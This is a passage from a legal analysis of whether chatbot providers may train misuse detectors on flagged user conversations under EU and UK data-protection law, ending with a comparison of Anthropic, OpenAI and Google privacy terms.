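A provider could probably meet this standard for scanning, because the people it most wants to catch would be the first to opt out. It would have more trouble justifying the use of a single training example. Losing one conversation will hardly affect a detector trained on thousands, so the provider should usually remove it. An exception might be a rare and dangerous kind of request for which the provider has only a handful of examples.

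The former partner has the same right, but she can't use it unless she knows about the conversation. The GDPR generally requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts in its web-scraping draft that this exception may cover scraped data, and a chatbot provider could make a similar argument. To notify the former partner, the provider would have to work out who she is and perhaps reveal what the user had typed.

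The provider could at least use a public notice to tell people who don't use the chatbot that conversations about them may enter a training set. If the former partner then objected, the provider would have to search its stored conversations for her name, which would be a further intrusion. Removing her details before training would protect her more reliably.

### Voluntary searches under the Digital Services Act

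The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries, such as hosting services and social media platforms. Under Article 7, a service doesn't lose its protection from liability solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The article doesn't give the service a lawful basis for processing personal data in the search. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, address the lawful basis for that processing.

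The consultation version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) called legitimate interest the most suitable lawful basis for services' voluntary searches for illegal content, since no law requires them. It also said that the searches should avoid personal data as far as possible. After the consultation, the EDPB (2026) reported that it had added a paragraph on the lawful basis and had acknowledged that services often need personal data to detect illegal content.

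Under the draft, services must meet the usual three conditions and should pay particular attention to users' expectations and to children. They should explain the specific interest they pursue and the concrete measures they take. The EDPB also warned that even a low error rate produces many errors on a large service. A service will probably need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks to the people concerned.

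Further limits apply if software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, such as closing an account. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid these limits, because the European Data Protection Board still treats the decision as fully automated if the reviewer "draws strongly" on the detector's score.

The draft guidelines cover training. In them, the EDPB noted that detection models often need large amounts of training data, and required services to follow the data-protection principles when training models as well as when using them. But it did not work through an example of a service training on its own users' messages. The draft therefore supports the view that legitimate interest can cover training, without showing when it does.

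The guidelines address intermediary services, so it is less certain whether they cover chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

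The EDPB found the interest in detection especially clear where a platform can spread illegal content to the public, but a chatbot usually answers one person. Article 7 concerns illegal content, while many misuse detectors also enforce a company's own rules. The DSA's recitals give online stalking as an example of illegal content, but asking for someone's address may be legal. These differences don't prevent a chatbot provider from relying on legitimate interest, because that basis comes from the GDPR, but the provider can't assume that the guidelines settle its case.

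### When a safety law creates a legal obligation

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. This basis would be attractive to a provider because it requires no balancing against each person's interests and carries no right to object under Article 21. But Article 6(3) requires the obligation to come from EU or member-state law, so a US safety statute doesn't qualify. That law must also determine the purpose of the processing, serve the public interest and be proportionate to its aim.

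In the DSA draft, the EDPB added that the obligation should be clear, precise and foreseeable, and that the law must indicate when and under what conditions a service may process data. A law that only permits a search doesn't meet this standard, so the EU's law on voluntary detection of child abuse material did not create an obligation to scan. The DSA also forbids the EU and its member states from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or transmit.

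More targeted duties can qualify, such as Article 18 of the DSA, which requires hosting services to notify the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices* announces practical examples for these notifications. The duty applies once the service has the information, so it supports making the report but not searching every conversation.

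The EU AI Act's duties look more relevant. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and track and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Its signatories agree to monitor models after release and to send initial incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code's suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging.

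The table compares these duties with the requirements of Article 6. The answers are estimates because they depend on how courts interpret laws that are still new.

| Duty | Basis for searching conversations? | Basis for training a detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a suspected threat to life (DSA) | No, only for making the report | No |
| Reporting serious incidents (AI Act) | Only to establish the facts of an incident | Unlikely |
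| Reducing systemic risk (AI Act) | Arguable for risks such as biological weapons | Weaker, because other measures may be enough |
| Monitoring under the code of practice | Not on its own, because signing is voluntary | Not on its own |

Incident reporting fits Article 6 of the GDPR best because the AI Act specifies what triggers a report and who receives it. The duty to reduce systemic risk requires a result but leaves the method to the provider, which might scan conversations, train its model to refuse, or restrict access to the model. Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, the Act also should not be read as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one.

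The strongest counterargument comes from the EDPB's position on protecting minors. Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect them. This duty is also broadly worded, yet the EDPB accepts that it may count as a legal obligation where the processing is necessary and proportionate. A provider could argue that the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk works the same way for a detector of requests about biological weapons. The argument would not extend to the former partner's conversation, because one person's search for an address is nowhere near a systemic risk.

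### Recognised legitimate interests in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a separate lawful basis for "recognised legitimate interests", which include detecting, investigating or preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. An organisation that relies on it must show that the processing is necessary, but needn't weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it processes.

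The crime condition has the same wording as the condition that exempts a new purpose from the compatibility test. A UK provider that meets it could therefore skip both the five compatibility factors and the balancing test, but would still have to show that it needs real conversations for training. People can still object to the processing. For harmful but lawful content, the provider would have to rely on ordinary legitimate interest.

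The safeguarding condition covers children and adults at risk. An adult is at risk if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that they have care needs, face harm and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. The former partner's medical treatment alone doesn't establish this. The condition is more likely to apply to a detector that looks for children in danger.

### The proposed Article 88c

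In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The article would have confirmed that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned prevail. It came with safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. The package also contained a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special-category data in AI.

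Article 88c might have helped misuse detectors less than other AI systems. A detector is an AI system, so on a plain reading users could have objected unconditionally to both its training and its operation. Someone planning misuse could then have opted out of being scanned, unless legislators had added an exception.

The Council, which represents the member states, opposed Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, goes too far, because deleting the article would leave the existing legitimate-interest basis intact. Private companies often rely on that basis for AI training, according to the EDPB's web-scraping draft, and they would still have to pass the ordinary three-part test.

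As of White's October 2026 report, Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the package, so providers cannot yet rely on the proposal. The Commission and the EDPB have also been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, but do not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

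## Sensitive and criminal-offence data

A legitimate interest would not let the provider train on details of the former partner's medical treatment. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process special-category data, such as health data, unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. Article 10 lets a private company process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. A provider can therefore have no right to use the conversation even if it passes the compatibility and balancing tests.

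### Why detectors run into these rules

Article 9 covers data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Several common detectors look for these subjects. For example, a self-harm detector searches for signs of mental distress. If the provider stores the detector's score with an account, the score is new health data that the user never typed.

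For other detectors the sensitive details are mostly incidental, so a provider can often remove them. It cannot do so when those details are what the detector has to learn.

| Detector | Sensitive data it is likely to meet | Would an example still be useful without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The user's mental health | Rarely, because the distress is the signal |
| Extremism | Political opinions and religious beliefs | Rarely, because the detector must distinguish strong belief from support for violence |
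| Harassment | The target's religion, ethnicity or sexuality | Sometimes, but many insults refer to them |
| Fraud | Suspected offences, and sometimes health or sex life | Often, apart from the suspicion itself |
| Stalking | Almost anything about the person sought | Usually |

### Inferred facts and mixed datasets

The CJEU reads Article 9 broadly. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. Article 9 does not list names, but a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the name of a spouse or partner. The CJEU held that publishing data from which people could deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as processing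 special-category data.

Chatbot users often reveal facts in this way. Someone who asks how to fit dialysis around a work trip has disclosed an illness without naming it. The deduction does not have to be certain. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about a German pharmacy, the CJEU treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. The court has not said how likely a deduction must be, and if every possible deduction counted, almost any long conversation would be sensitive. A provider can argue that remote inferences should not count, but it would struggle to say the same of a score designed to estimate whether a user is suicidal.

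Under the 2023 judgment on Meta's data practices (C-252/21), if an organisation collects data as a set and cannot separate sensitive from ordinary items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. This holds even if the sensitive information is incorrect or the organisation did not want it.

If a provider scanned 500,000 samples at a time, as OpenAI's team did, and one in 1,000 mentioned an identifiable person's health, the set would contain 500 sensitive samples. On a strict reading, the provider would need an exception for the other 499,500 as well. It could filter the conversations before copying them into a training set, but the judgment doesn't make clear whether filtering after collection lifts the ban on processing the rest. The filter would also have to process the sensitive samples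 to find them.

In an interim ruling of May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. It reasoned that, in this setting, the ban on using third parties' sensitive data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. It drew on CJEU case law on search engines, which cannot check every page in advance. A chatbot provider could make a similar argument about sensitive details mentioned incidentally in conversations. The argument would be weaker, because the provider selects and labels the conversations it trains on, and the people mentioned in them rarely know to ask for removal.

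### Five exceptions a provider might claim

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the person concerned, who must know what they are agreeing to. It suits training better than scanning, because offenders could opt out of being scanned. *Designing for Safety* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), an industry-backed think tank, also notes this problem. Developers can still train a detector on data from people who agree, such as volunteers who could write examples or donate old conversations.

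Relying on consent may yield too few examples. At the 0.04% rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found, a million prompts would contain about 400 examples. If one user in twenty consented, and those users were typical, the provider would have about 20. They probably wouldn't be typical, because people who agree to share a conversation about suicide may differ from those who refuse. Users can also withdraw consent later, and they can't consent for anyone else they mention.

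The vital-interests exception covers emergencies. CIPL describes it as protecting the person whose data the organisation uses, so a platform can't readily rely on it to keep an offender out. The GDPR's wording is slightly wider, because the processing may also protect someone else's life. Either way, the person whose data are used must be physically or legally incapable of consenting. A provider might use the exception to send an ambulance to a user who has stopped responding after an overdose. It could hardly use it to train a detector to protect unknown future users. The exception also doesn't apply to a stalker who is able to consent but would refuse.

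Data that a person has "manifestly made public" are also exempt, but a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't meet this condition. In the Meta judgment, the CJEU asked whether users had deliberately chosen, for instance through their settings, to show information to an unlimited number of people. A public forum post about the writer's own depression could qualify, so a provider could use such posts in a self-harm detector if it also had a lawful basis. A chatbot user who sends a friend a link to a conversation hasn't chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. The exception covers only what people reveal about themselves, so it wouldn't apply if the user had posted the former partner's diagnosis on a public page, because the partner would not have made it public herself.

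Substantial public interest is the condition that best fits a misuse detector. It doesn't depend on the cooperation of the people concerned, and preventing suicide or terrorism is in the public interest. But Article 9(2)(g) requires a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate and include specific safeguards. According to CIPL, such law largely does not yet exist for safety work by private companies. A provider cannot substitute its own assessment of the detector's value for that legal basis.

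The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) also needs a basis in EU or national law. Germany has one in section 27 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A planned study of a new way to recognise suicidal messages might qualify. Routine retraining is unlikely to qualify, for the same reasons it usually falls outside the presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose.

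In the EU, then, a provider has reasonable options for using volunteers' data and people's own public posts, and for conducting genuine studies, but it has no general exception for training on private conversations, where most of the relevant examples occur.

### Whether a flag is criminal-offence data

A flag for suspected stalking or fraud may fall under Article 10, which does not define data "relating to" offences. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the CJEU held that information about a judicial investigation and a trial is offence data whether or not the person was convicted. An accusation can therefore be enough in some circumstances.

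A detector's flag is less closely tied to a criminal case than an investigation is. It may mean only that the text resembles earlier violations of the provider's rules, and many of those rules prohibit conduct that is lawful. The user who asked for the former partner's address may have committed no offence. If every such flag counted as offence data, a private company could hardly run a spam filter without special legal authority.

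Whether Article 10 applies to a misuse label probably depends on what the provider records and how it uses the record. A score of 0.8 for "asks for a private person's address" describes a text, but a reviewer's note on a named account that reads "Suspected stalker, refer to police" describes a person and an offence, and a provider should assume that Article 10 applies to it. The cases between these two are unsettled. Neutral category names may help if they describe the content more accurately, but they won't help a provider that treats the category as an accusation when it decides whom to ban or report.

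When training a detector, the provider can often avoid the question of whether Article 10 applies by labelling the text of a request as harmful and leaving out the account, the user's name and the reviewer's suspicion. This is harder with account histories, because a detector that looks for fraud across many conversations may learn from the record of suspicions that Article 10 protects.

### The UK's conditions for private organisations

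In the UK, section 11 of the Data Protection Act 2018 includes the "alleged commission of offences" in the definition of criminal-offence data, so a reviewer's note of suspected fraud qualifies. But Schedule 1 of the Act lists statutory conditions under which private organisations may process sensitive data for safety purposes. Most providers lack such a list in the EU.

The broadest of these for misuse detection concerns unlawful acts. The processing must be necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act, and asking for consent must be likely to prejudice that aim. Processing special-category data must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, but this requirement does not apply to offence data. The Act does not define "unlawful act". On its face the phrase is wider than "crime", but it does not cover conduct that only breaks a company's rules.

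This condition fits scanning better than training. Asking a suspected stalker for permission to scan would warn them, but asking them months later whether their conversation may be used for training might not prejudice anything, especially if the provider has already closed the account. A provider could answer that a detector trained only on conversations from people who agree would miss the people it most needs to catch. That argument is fair if the provider has evidence for it, but the provider has to show that the detector needs the sensitive details as well as the conversation.

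The fraud condition covers only disclosures through an anti-fraud organisation, such as a body that shares fraud data among banks, and the use of data disclosed in this way. A provider that trains a fraud detector on its own users' conversations would have to rely on the unlawful-acts condition instead.

The safeguarding condition suits self-harm detectors better. It covers processing necessary to protect children, or adults at risk, from neglect or physical, mental or emotional harm. The organisation must have a reason for acting without consent, for example that it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it. The condition covers protecting a type of individual as well as a particular one, which helps with training because a detector protects future users who cannot yet be identified. A provider could make a good case for a detector that recognises suicidal teenagers. Its case is weaker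 for adults in general, because most lack the care needs that make an adult "at risk".

To rely on these conditions, a provider generally needs an "appropriate policy document" that explains how it complies with the data-protection principles and how long it keeps the data. CIPL notes that the recognised legitimate interests Parliament added in 2025 supply a lawful basis under Article 6, but that special-category data still need a separate Article 9 assessment. The new interests therefore don't replace these conditions.

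### The AI Act's permission to correct bias

EU legislators have created one relevant exception based on substantial public interest, but it concerns bias. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amendment, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. A misuse detector therefore no longer has to be a high-risk system to qualify.

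The final text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits the permission for other systems to biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
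- The organisation limits re-use technically and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
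- Its processing records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Suppose a provider suspects that its extremism detector treats Muslim users unfairly. It tests the detector on 20,000 harmless conversations in which users mention practising Islam and 20,000 other harmless conversations. The detector wrongly flags 40 of the first set and 10 of the second. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap, and the false flags could lead to bans or referrals to the police, so the bias affects fundamental rights. To run the test, the provider had to know which conversations revealed a religion, and Article 4a can allow it to use that information.

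The provider would first have to try something less intrusive. A developer can write sentences about attending a mosque, replace "mosque" with "church", and compare the detector's scores without using anyone's data. If that reveals the problem well enough, the provider doesn't meet the condition on other data. Using real conversations is easier to justify for biases that such substitutions would miss, such as bias against a dialect or a mixture of English and Arabic that developers can't imitate convincingly.

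Article 4a also covers correcting the bias, which can involve training. A provider whose detector treated the phrase "black women" as hateful, as OpenAI's early version did, could argue that it strictly needs some real, harmless conversations to teach the detector that the phrase isn't hateful in itself. It would have to delete those conversations once it had corrected the bias, so it couldn't keep them to check later versions. On a plain reading, it couldn't send them to an outside labelling company either.

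Article 4a may allow a provider to use special-category data to correct a bias, such as a detector missing suicidal messages from one ethnic group more often than from others. It does not allow the provider to use that data to improve the detector's general accuracy, for example when it misses a third of suicidal messages from every group. If every missed case counted as a bias, the "strictly necessary" condition and the duty to delete the data would hardly limit the provider. The article also covers only special-category data, so it does not authorise the use of data about suspected offences, which falls under Article 10 of the GDPR.

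The legislators considered misuse detectors. The same amendment bans AI systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that can generate such material without being intended to, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent it. Recital 12 lists content classification and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. For providers that keep control of their systems, it also mentions ways to follow up and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". But under the revised Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR except through Article 4a and the sandbox exception in Article 59. A provider may therefore need a detector to keep its image generator lawful, and still have to find its own Article 9 exception to train that detector on sensitive conversations.

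### The proposed exception for leftover sensitive data

The Commission's proposed Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR would address sensitive data that end up in AI datasets unintentionally. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, an analysis by a privacy practitioner, developers would have to avoid collecting sensitive data and erase any they found. If erasure took disproportionate effort, they would have to protect the data and keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Developers would still need a lawful basis under Article 6.

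The member states tightened this proposal during their negotiations. According to ztfr.eu, they limited the exception to data that remain in a dataset incidentally and residually, and allowed developers to skip erasure only if it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate. They also added regular checks that the safeguards work, and documentation throughout the system's life.

Governments disagreed about whether the exception was too generous or had become too small to be useful. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected in March that an exception for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and fragment the law. In the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained in June that the changes to the article and the removal of Article 88c left little real simplification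 for AI. The Council's presidency still kept the exception in its list of simplifications in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

The negotiating position announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) keeps the exception. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that it would cover only leftover data that nobody collected deliberately. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. KIberblick also reports that the position includes an Article 88 bis, which would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest for AI, although earlier compromise texts had dropped Article 88c. None of this is law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

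For misuse detectors, the exception would mainly ease the problem created by the Meta judgment. One overlooked medical detail among 500,000 conversations would no longer put the whole set under the ban if the developer had taken the required precautions. The exception would do little for the former-partner conversation once a reviewer had read it, because the provider would then know about her treatment and have to delete that detail. It would not help a developer train a self-harm detector on users' distress, because a developer who selects conversations because they reveal distress is collecting health data deliberately.

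### The dispute over narrow readings

CIPL argues that the narrow reading of Article 9 in the EU keeps effective safety tools out of use. Its July 2026 report, which followed a roundtable with industry and regulators, deals mostly with biometric checks, but the legal argument applies equally to detectors that read text. CIPL argues that companies' duties to keep users safe don't give them a legal basis for using the data they need to do so. It wants regulators to weigh the risks of doing nothing alongside the risks of processing the data. It also wants legislators to recognise specified safety purposes, such as fraud prevention, as substantial public interests.

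CIPL's main example is a dating platform that asks new users for a short video selfie. The platform uses the video to find duplicate accounts, keep out people it has already banned, and support age checks. CIPL reports that the video check reduced users' exposure to "bad-actor accounts" by about 60% in the markets where it launched. The check now covers most of the platform's users worldwide but has not launched in Europe.

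The example shows the harm a legal restriction might do, but the evidence is weak. CIPL doesn't name the platform, give a source for the figure, or explain how the platform identified bad actors and measured exposure to them. The check also compares faces, so its success doesn't show how much sensitive training data would improve a text detector. A company might also have reasons other than the law for not launching a product in Europe.

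CIPL's analysis of the legal problem is stronger, although it points to missing legislation more than to narrow interpretation of existing law. Regulators can interpret "vital interests" broadly, but they can't create the EU or national law that Article 9(2)(g) requires. The UK's Schedule 1 shows that legislators can write conditions that private organisations can rely on while still requiring the processing to be necessary.

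The Commission's draft of Article 4a proposed to lower the standard for processing sensitive data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted in their January 2026 comments on the draft that undetected bias can harm individuals and society. But they insisted that processing sensitive data remains forbidden in principle and that exceptions must be narrow, so they wanted strict necessity restored and the permission limited to cases where the risk from bias was serious enough. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, adds in a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, that data-protection authorities must keep a central role wherever personal data are involved (*EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*, 2026).

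IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports a related objection from Marina Kaljurand, one of the Parliament's rapporteurs for the package. She thought a special permission for AI implied that AI systems handle data more safely than other kinds of processing and so need fewer safeguards. Misuse detectors give some reason to doubt that, because a false alarm for extremism or suicide risk attaches a false and sensitive claim to a person.

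The legislators restored the strict necessity requirement but kept the extension to all AI systems, so the authorities got only part of what they asked for. The same compromise could work for misuse detectors. A law could name particular harms, such as suicide and terrorism, and let providers train on sensitive conversations under Article 4a's conditions on alternatives, access and deletion. Such a law would give a self-harm detector the legal basis it now lacks in the EU.

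## What providers tell users about flagged conversations

If the user who asked for the former partner's address had switched off the setting that lets the provider train on conversations, the provider might still use the conversation to train a misuse detector. That depends on the provider's privacy terms, which also matter legally because they tell users the provider's purposes for using their data.

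### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tell consumers

Anthropic discloses that it trains misuse detectors on flagged conversations, including those of users who have opted out of model training. Under its privacy policy of 8 July 2026, which ConductAtlas reproduces alongside the previous version, users can opt out in their settings, but Anthropic "will use" their conversations for model improvement if they are flagged for safety review. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a further change to the policy on 12 September. In December, Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* still listed flagged conversations as a source of training data.

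OpenAI's terms are less clear. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, the company does not train its models on new conversations once a user has opted out, unless the user sends feedback on them. But OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (updated 24 August 2026) lists preventing misuse, including by "monitoring any Content", separately from improving the service. The policy doesn't mention training detectors under either purpose.

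The opt-out may therefore cover every model OpenAI trains, or only the models that power ChatGPT. If it covers only the ChatGPT models, OpenAI could train detectors on flagged conversations as part of preventing misuse. The company trained its 2022 detector on live traffic, but a user who reads both pages can't tell whether it still trains detectors this way.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
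| Do flagged conversations train misuse detectors? | Yes | Not stated |
| Does opting out of training prevent this? | No | Unclear |
| How long does the company keep flagged content? | Up to 2 years | No fixed period for banned content or accounts |
| How long does it keep detector scores? | Up to 7 years | Not stated |
| Who may read flagged conversations? | Designated safety staff | Authorised staff and outside service providers |

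Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the company's retention periods, as of July 2026. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. It can keep a flagged conversation for two years, and the conversation's score for five years after that. During those five years, nobody can reread the conversation to check whether the flag was a mistake. Old scores may help Anthropic recognise repeat offenders, but under the storage limitation rule it would have to justify keeping them for so long.

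It is also unclear whether the two-year limit applies to copies in a training set. Anthropic says in its training notice that how long it keeps training data depends partly on how long the models trained on it remain in service. OpenAI may keep banned content to protect its services, and it lists the factors that determine how long but gives no maximum.

Anthropic says only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read conversations to enforce the usage policy, and only when they need to. Its July 2026 policy also lets it share data with service providers to investigate abuse. As of December 2026, OpenAI explicitly allows both authorised staff and service providers to read conversations when investigating abuse, and it may send selected content to service providers for annotation and safety work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says reviewers also look at the surrounding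 conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. People outside the company might therefore read about the former partner's medical treatment.

Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026) reports that Google keeps Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours for purposes including abuse detection, even if the user has turned activity tracking off. According to the post, if human annotators have reviewed a conversation, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. The audit is a blog post, which is weaker evidence than the companies' own pages, and it doesn't cover whether Google trains misuse detectors on these conversations.

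### What a flag does to an opt-out

Anthropic's exception also affects people who did nothing wrong. As of August 2026, a flag from Anthropic's safety classifiers is enough to allow these further uses, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Because serious misuse is rare, many flags are false alarms. A user who needs an address to serve court papers could be flagged by mistake and lose the benefit of the opt-out.

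The exception gives developers the near misses they need to reduce false alarms, but only from conversations that the current detector flagged. If the detector misses a stalker who has opted out, the stalker's conversation stays out of the training set unless the user reports it. A detector retrained only on flagged conversations could keep missing the same kinds of misuse, so developers still need conversations from volunteers, red-teamers or users who allow training.

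### How Anthropic's exception widened

Until 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms had the opposite default. In the policy that took effect on 19 February 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on users' conversations, with flagged conversations as one exception. It could use those to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its usage policy. The same clause in an undated earlier version, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, listed "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team" among these uses. The July 2025 version of a help page, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, called these models "trust and safety classifiers".

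Anthropic then changed the default for everyone else. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* reports that the company emailed users about new terms that let it train on their conversations unless they opted out. The terms took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

By January 2026, the exception for flagged conversations was also wider. In the version that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic states that it "will" use these conversations, where it earlier stated that it "may". That version omits the words that limited the trained models to the Trust and Safety team, and adds "advance AI safety research" to the purposes. Anthropic's summary of the autumn 2025 changes covers the new training setting and longer retention, but not the wider exception.

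The old terms were broader than their main clause suggests. In a separate paragraph on de-identified data, Anthropic said it used flagged content to train "internal generative models" as well as classifiers. The 2026 versions refer to "trust and safety internal classification and generative models", which may limit both kinds of model to safety work. In July 2026, Anthropic also broadened that paragraph's description of what its systems flag, from potential violations of its usage policy to "harmful content" and potential violations of any of its policies.

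Anthropic separates the content from the user's ID before this training, but it can reconnect the two to enforce its terms. The data are therefore pseudonymised and still personal data under the GDPR. The former partner's name also stays in the text after Anthropic removes the user's ID.

### Whether "AI safety research" is specific enough

The first two purposes in the exception, detecting harmful content and enforcing policies, are probably specific enough. A user can understand from them that a flagged conversation may help the company recognise similar requests.

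"Advance AI safety research" is much vaguer. In its training notice, Anthropic describes research into what makes models give harmful, biased or inaccurate answers, which alignment techniques work, and how AI affects society. A user whose request for an address was flagged couldn't tell from the phrase whether the conversation would help train a stalking detector or appear in a study of how people use chatbots after a breakup. In its 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the Article 29 Working Party gave "future research" and "IT-security purposes" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. OpenAI's general reference to preventing misuse may therefore also need more detail if it covers training.

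Anthropic could invoke the GDPR's presumption in favour of scientific research, but the exception allows "model improvement", which includes routine product development. The July 2026 policy also lists "Scientific Research" as a legal basis for training models. Article 6(1) of the GDPR contains no such basis, so in the EU Anthropic would have to rely on another basis listed in the policy, most likely legitimate interest.

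The training notice makes the problem worse. In it, Anthropic says it may use the same material at several stages, from pre-training to building safety tools, and again for newer models. It describes the resulting models as general-purpose. On a plain reading, a conversation flagged for safety could therefore help train the next version of Claude, which is the hardest kind of reuse to justify under the compatibility test. Anthropic may not do this in practice, since it tells consumers on its help page that flagged conversations may improve "internal trust and safety models". If that is the limit, Anthropic could say so in the policy and name the research it has in mind, such as studying how people evade its detectors.

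In the EU and UK, the right to object still applies where the opt-out doesn't, but the former partner would not learn from either company's terms that there was a conversation to object to.

### Conversations from business customers

Suppose instead that a dating app has built an assistant on the provider's model, and the user asks that assistant for the address. The app's owner is then the controller, and the provider is normally its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the provider handles the data only on the owner's documented instructions. If a processor breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing.

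If the provider trains its own detector without the owner's agreement, it breaks its instructions and takes on a controller's duties. It would need its own lawful basis and would have to explain the training to people who may not know whose model answered them.

The simplest contractual commitment is not to train on customer data. By default, OpenAI doesn't use data from its business products to improve its models. If customers choose to share data, OpenAI uses it to measure quality and for future evaluation and training. As with the company's consumer opt-out, it's unclear whether "models" includes misuse detectors.

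Anthropic's older statement, *Data input controls and audit*, describes a different approach, in which the company trained on data from its business API only with the customer's permission, after de-identification and "at the customer's direction as a processor". Calling Anthropic a processor is convincing if the customer wants a detector for its own app. But if Anthropic wants a better detector for all its customers, the purpose is Anthropic's own, even with the customer's permission. The contract would then be more accurate if it named each company as a controller for its own purposes. The dating app would have to justify handing over the conversation, and the provider would have to justify training on it.

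A provider that stores flagged conversations to enforce its own usage policy is arguably pursuing its own purpose, which may not fit the role of a processor even before any training starts. The same statement gave a 90-day limit on keeping business prompts that might break Anthropic's rules. Under its current terms for business customers, Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and scores for up to seven, the same periods as for consumers. It may also anonymise a customer's data for research if the contract permits.

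Some customers can negotiate less monitoring. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* says that eligible Azure OpenAI customers may apply to modify the monitoring, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Other customers have zero data retention, so the provider has no stored conversations to train on.

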